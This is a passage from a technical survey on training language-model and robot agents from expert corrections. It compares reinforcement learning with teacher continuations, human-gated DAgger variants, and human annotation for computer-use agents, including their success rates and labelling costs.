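GRPO took 1.67 hours to first exceed 50.4% on the same machine, and a variant called Dr.GRPO took 2.09 hours, about 4.5 and 5.6 times as long as the continuation method. After roughly the same computing time as the continuations used, neither reinforcement learning method had improved by a full percentage point.

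The exact ratios are uncertain because each method ran only once and each score has an interval of nearly two points either way. GRPO was improving by about three points an hour, so moving the target score by that much would put its ratio anywhere from about three to six. GRPO was slower here, but it needed no expert, only correct answers to the 4,096 other questions it trained on, so it is still an option for a team that has answers but no suitable expert.

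### One round of collection or many

All of these continuations came from a single round, so they address the first student's mistakes but not those of the student trained on them. The students were also small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Longer tasks may need longer continuations, particularly if recovery requires a new plan instead of a local repair.

*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested short continuations collected over repeated rounds. In its method, OLIVE, the current student takes the first five or ten turns, the expert takes up to five more, and the student trains on the expert's turns before the next batch of attempts. OLIVE keeps every continuation, as was done with the short continuations above.

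With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the expert, OLIVE reached 40.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 22.3% for ordinary distillation and 37.1% for the best distillation variant. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the student succeeded in 0.1% of attempts before training, 0% after distillation, and 7.5% after OLIVE, about half of the expert's 15.6%. The student's near-zero starting rate is another case of the cold-start problem, which written continuations reduce. OLIVE had the highest score on four of the five benchmarks and came within half a point of the best method on the fifth, BabyAI.

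In another ScienceWorld experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was the expert and supplied only text. A student trained on a fixed set of demonstrations stopped improving after two passes. OLIVE was behind during those two passes but kept improving, and after five it was ahead by 13%. This suggests that stopping after a single round misses some improvement. However, the demonstration student reused one expert attempt per problem, while OLIVE collected new expert turns in every pass. If each problem came up once per pass, OLIVE's expert wrote up to 25 turns per problem over the five passes and had to read five different student histories.

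OLIVE's training time also helps explain the 15-fold gap on ALFWorld. On single-answer reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues found that OLIVE took about as much GPU time as distillation, and that a version that lets the student start its next attempts while the expert is still writing took 28% less. OLIVE also has the expert write text, but it needs new attempts throughout training. Most of the saving on ALFWorld therefore probably came from collecting the data only once, and a team that repeats the collection after every update would probably lose much of it.

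## Human experts correcting web and computer-use agents

In almost all experiments so far, the expert correcting a language-model agent was another model. People are an obvious alternative, particularly for tasks that no model does well. A person supplied the labels in the original kart experiment, but only had to look at a small picture of a track and move a joystick. Correcting an agent on a website or in a code repository takes much more work.

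### Why relabelling is hard for people

A person has to read what the agent has done before judging what it should do next. A history of 20,000 tokens is about as long as 15,000 words of ordinary prose and takes about an hour to read, whereas a model can process it for about 2 cents at the prices assumed earlier. In practice, a person would skim and might miss the sentence where the agent chose the wrong file.

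DAgger also requires people to name actions without seeing the results. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) explains why this makes the labels worse when the expert is driving a car. Drivers steer by watching how the car responds, but if the student has full control, turning the wheel does nothing. If control switches at random, the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering, and people may overcorrect. Delay matters less on a website, which usually waits for the next click. But a person who names a click without seeing the next page can't notice their own mistakes either.

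Agents also need reasoning to learn from, but people don't normally write theirs down as they work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recorded people doing tasks on their own computers. A model fine-tuned on about 27,000 recordings of actions without reasoning solved only 4.4% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Asking people for their reasons afterwards may not work. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that operates computers and phones, describes a pilot study that failed to add reasoning to recorded actions because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotators had been thinking. The researchers then had annotators think aloud while working, and matched the transcripts to their clicks.

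### Deciding when a person takes over

Robotics researchers met some of these problems earlier. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the student drives while a person watches. The person takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe and keeps it until they choose to hand it back. Only the actions from these stretches enter the dataset:

$$\mathcal D_i=\{(o_t,\,\pi_e(x_t)) \;:\; g(x_t)=1\}$$

Here $g$ is 1 while the person is in control, $x_t$ is the full situation as the person perceives it, and $o_t$ is the part the student receives.

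Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars for roughly a kilometre per method. The student trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger student had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger student did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to establish a difference.

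HG-DAgger requires constant attention, and taking over has a cost of its own. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the person as

$$B = L\cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control, $D$ is the number of actions the person takes, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L+20$, while two interventions of ten actions cost only $4L+20$.

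LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, which uses a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ greatly from the person's. If so, the person takes over. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when to return control to the robot, and often does so too soon. LazyDAgger instead compares the person's actual actions with the robot's proposed ones, and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold.

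In ten attempts to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches of control between the robot and a person, while SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53. The person took 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger, so LazyDAgger reduces the person's burden if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. The person was helping during this test and the robot didn't learn from the help, so the result measures how well the robot performs with assistance.

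The same group's next method sets a budget for interruptions. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot call a person if

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta \quad\text{or}\quad 1-\hat Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))>\beta$$

Novelty is the disagreement between several policies trained on different samples of the data. $\hat Q$ estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task, counting later success for less. The condition on $\hat Q$ catches familiar states where the robot needs precision, such as when it places a ring over a peg. The person chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that about that share of previously visited states exceeds it.

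The table gives results for a simulated robot that puts a ring on a peg. The columns on human effort show averages per successful training episode.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Successes alone, out of 100 | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 24 | | |
| SafeDAgger | Program | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Program | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
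| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Program | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

The cloned student received extra demonstrations roughly matching the average number of human actions in the interactive methods, so the gap between 24 and 57 successes is good evidence that corrections can teach more than the same amount of additional demonstration. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may simply come from having more human labels, since the person took about 42% of the actions with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger.

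HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the 97 actions per episode that the robot takes on its own. If that watching isn't counted, ThriftyDAgger saves the person time only when the overhead of an intervention exceeds about 38 actions. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants also took slightly fewer actions and played a memory game between calls for help.

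Robotics researchers still use human-gated corrections. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) uses DAgger-style corrections to improve a robot on tasks such as folding boxes. The policy already moves the robot roughly as it should, so correcting it is easier than steering the robot through the whole task. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the correction starts from a point before the error compounded rather than from when it became visible. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) calls a person when the measured contact force differs from the predicted one, so one expert can supervise several robots.

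These rules won't necessarily work for language-model agents. A program can pause an agent at any turn, which makes a handover safer than in a moving car, but detecting mistakes is harder. In He and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, the student made its decisive mistakes with near certainty, so a rule that requests help when the student seems uncertain would miss many of them. A separate estimate of the chance of success might catch more.

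### Sharing control of a browser

Several studies have measured how people and language-model agents work together but did not train the agent on the people's actions. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that shows the agent's proposed action for up to five seconds and carries it out if the user doesn't object. The user can also pause the agent, take any number of steps and hand control back, much as in HG-DAgger.

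Three of the researchers tested it on 27 tasks from WebArena.

| Who acts | Tasks solved | Agent steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps and success almost doubled, as one would expect if a few mistakes caused many of the failures. With the much weaker Llama model, the person took 47% of the steps. GPT-4o and a person together beat a person alone by less than two tasks, and the people knew the tool well because they had built it. The step counts also leave out the time spent watching, which could reach about half a minute per task with GPT-4o.

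For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same extension to collect 400 attempts from 20 people, who each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. On the set tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24. On the tasks people chose, the agent averaged 72 seconds and the person 14.

People stepped in to break loops and correct wrong clicks, but also to handle menus and captchas or express preferences they hadn't stated. Some rarely intervened. Some took over late and finished the task themselves, which would produce a continuation like those in on-policy expert corrections. Others made early, brief corrections and handed control back, which would produce short continuations. The kind of training data a human-gated method collects therefore depends on who is supervising, and a turn that nobody interrupted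 isn't necessarily a good one.

Huq and colleagues trained models on these records only to predict when a user would intervene. The trained models were 61–63% more accurate than the untrained ones, and users rated agents with these predictions 36.8% more useful. Such a predictor could trigger calls to an expert, as ThriftyDAgger's two conditions do, though its predictions would reflect people's habits of intervening as well as the agent's mistakes.

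### Training on people's corrections

UI-TARS-2 comes close to DAgger with human experts. Annotators work through tasks in a virtual computer or browser, and at each step the latest version of the model proposes actions with its reasoning. The annotator accepts a proposal or replaces it with a better thought and action, then sees the result. High-quality attempts go into the next round of supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers regularly update both the model and the tasks. For the earlier UI-TARS, annotators corrected errors after the attempt had ended.

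This supervision is only partly on-policy, although the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes it as "strictly on-policy". If an annotator replaces a bad click before it happens, the next state is one the student might not have reached alone. As in SCoRe, the data shows how to avoid the mistake but not how to recover from it. Annotators could let some mistakes happen before correcting them, though this would make attempts longer.

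The published scores don't isolate what the corrections contributed. After the final round of supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 43.0% on OSWorld, 64.6% on AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and 83.7% on Online-Mind2Web (live websites), compared with 42.5%, 64.2% and 75.8% for the previous version, UI-TARS-1.5. Only the website score clearly improved, and the fine-tuning data also included synthetic examples and the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 47.5%, 73.3% and 88.2%.

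A controlled test would train two copies of the same student, one on human corrections and the other on human demonstrations that took the same number of hours to collect. The peg experiment made a similar comparison with a robot, but matched the number of actions instead of hours. For language-model agents, the best evidence that corrections beat additional demonstrations still comes from studies in which the expert was a model rather than a human.

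### Recording people at work

Human demonstrations of computer use are much better documented. Wang and colleagues collected AgentNet, a set of 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. The demonstrations could contain mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checks each step, and training skips the wrong ones, but the reasoning at the next step can point out the mistake and correct it. The demonstrations therefore include some examples of recovery, but from human mistakes rather than the student's.

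Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote the reasoning for the human actions. A 7B student trained on about 27,000 recordings with this reasoning solved 20–23% of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The result for training on bare actions was 4.4% on the original OSWorld. The full recipe included other changes, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The student learns from both a person, who chooses the actions, and a model, which explains them.

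A screenshot from just before a click can also reveal the answer, because the cursor may already be resting on the right button. The program behind AgentNet therefore uses the last distinct image from before the mouse started to move. *UI-Mate* (2026) also repairs such images, and has a model write the missing reasoning without changing the human's action. It then rejects any reasoning that reveals knowledge of the recorded answer, which LEAP's prompt was also meant to prevent. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers 55 hours of continuous video, which preserves the cursor's movements between clicks.

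*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) starts from 312 human recordings and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose alternative actions at the recorded states. This is nearly DAgger in reverse, since people provide the states and a model adds labels. The method makes good use of a small amount of human work but doesn't cover the states that the student's own mistakes lead to.

### Comparing people with model experts

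The human work on AgentNet took six months and cost about $20,000. Annotators completed roughly ten tasks an hour. That works out to about $9 an hour, or 19 seconds and 5 cents per action. The model-written reasoning added about 60 cents per task, or 3 cents per action. Students supplied about 42% of the accepted recordings, which may have kept the price down. By comparison, an action demonstrated by a model in the earlier pricing example cost about half a cent, including its reasoning.

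The 400 shared attempts that Huq and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how long corrections take. Huq and colleagues report 1,476 human steps in total, but their averages imply about 500. A human step took about 5 seconds of work if the first total is right, or 15 seconds if the second is. If the person had to watch the agent throughout, each step took about 27 or 81 seconds of attention, which is 1.4 or 4.2 times as long as a demonstrated action in AgentNet.

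In an eight-turn task where a mistake adds three turns, Li and Zhang's condition favours corrections if labelling an action takes the expert less than about 2.7 times as long as demonstrating one. If the expert has to watch constantly, the ratio could be above or below that limit. Reliably calling the expert only when needed would bring it below 1, excluding the time the expert needs to catch up on the history. Reducing the time spent watching therefore matters more than making each correction faster.

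Software repair is likely to be far more expensive. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to understand a failed attempt and write the next step, that correction costs $10, more than 400 times the 2.3 cents in the model example. At that price, people would have to reserve their corrections for tasks that models can't do or for checking a model expert's work.

People may be no more consistent than models. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), a person may act differently in the same state because of what they remember. This is less of a problem for a language-model agent, whose state includes the history of the attempt, but people still differ in their experience from other tasks. There are also often several good ways to proceed, so the test set built from AgentNet lists more than one acceptable action per step. Such variation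 is easy to average out with a model expert, which can answer the same question many times, but having two people label the same state would double the human work.

The case for human experts is strongest where no available model can do the task. *UI-Mate* notes that data collected by agents favours tasks those agents can already do, and adds recordings of people to cover other tasks. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) uses people to demonstrate hard cases on real devices, where captchas and other protections can stop an agent. In the 15 browser games used to test UI-TARS-2, OpenAI's computer-use agent averaged only 25% of the human score, and Anthropic's averaged 22%. Those agents date from 2025, so newer ones may be better experts. Games also keep score automatically, and reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2 from 44% to 60% of the human level without an expert.

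Preferences are different, because even a perfect model can't know which brand of toothpaste a user wants if the user hasn't said. Training on the user's correction would teach the agent to guess the same brand for everyone. This is the problem of privileged information again, and the better label is a question to the user. The original *UI-TARS* (2025) has an action for calling the user, intended for cases such as logging in, and an annotator could choose a similar action when the instructions leave a preference open.
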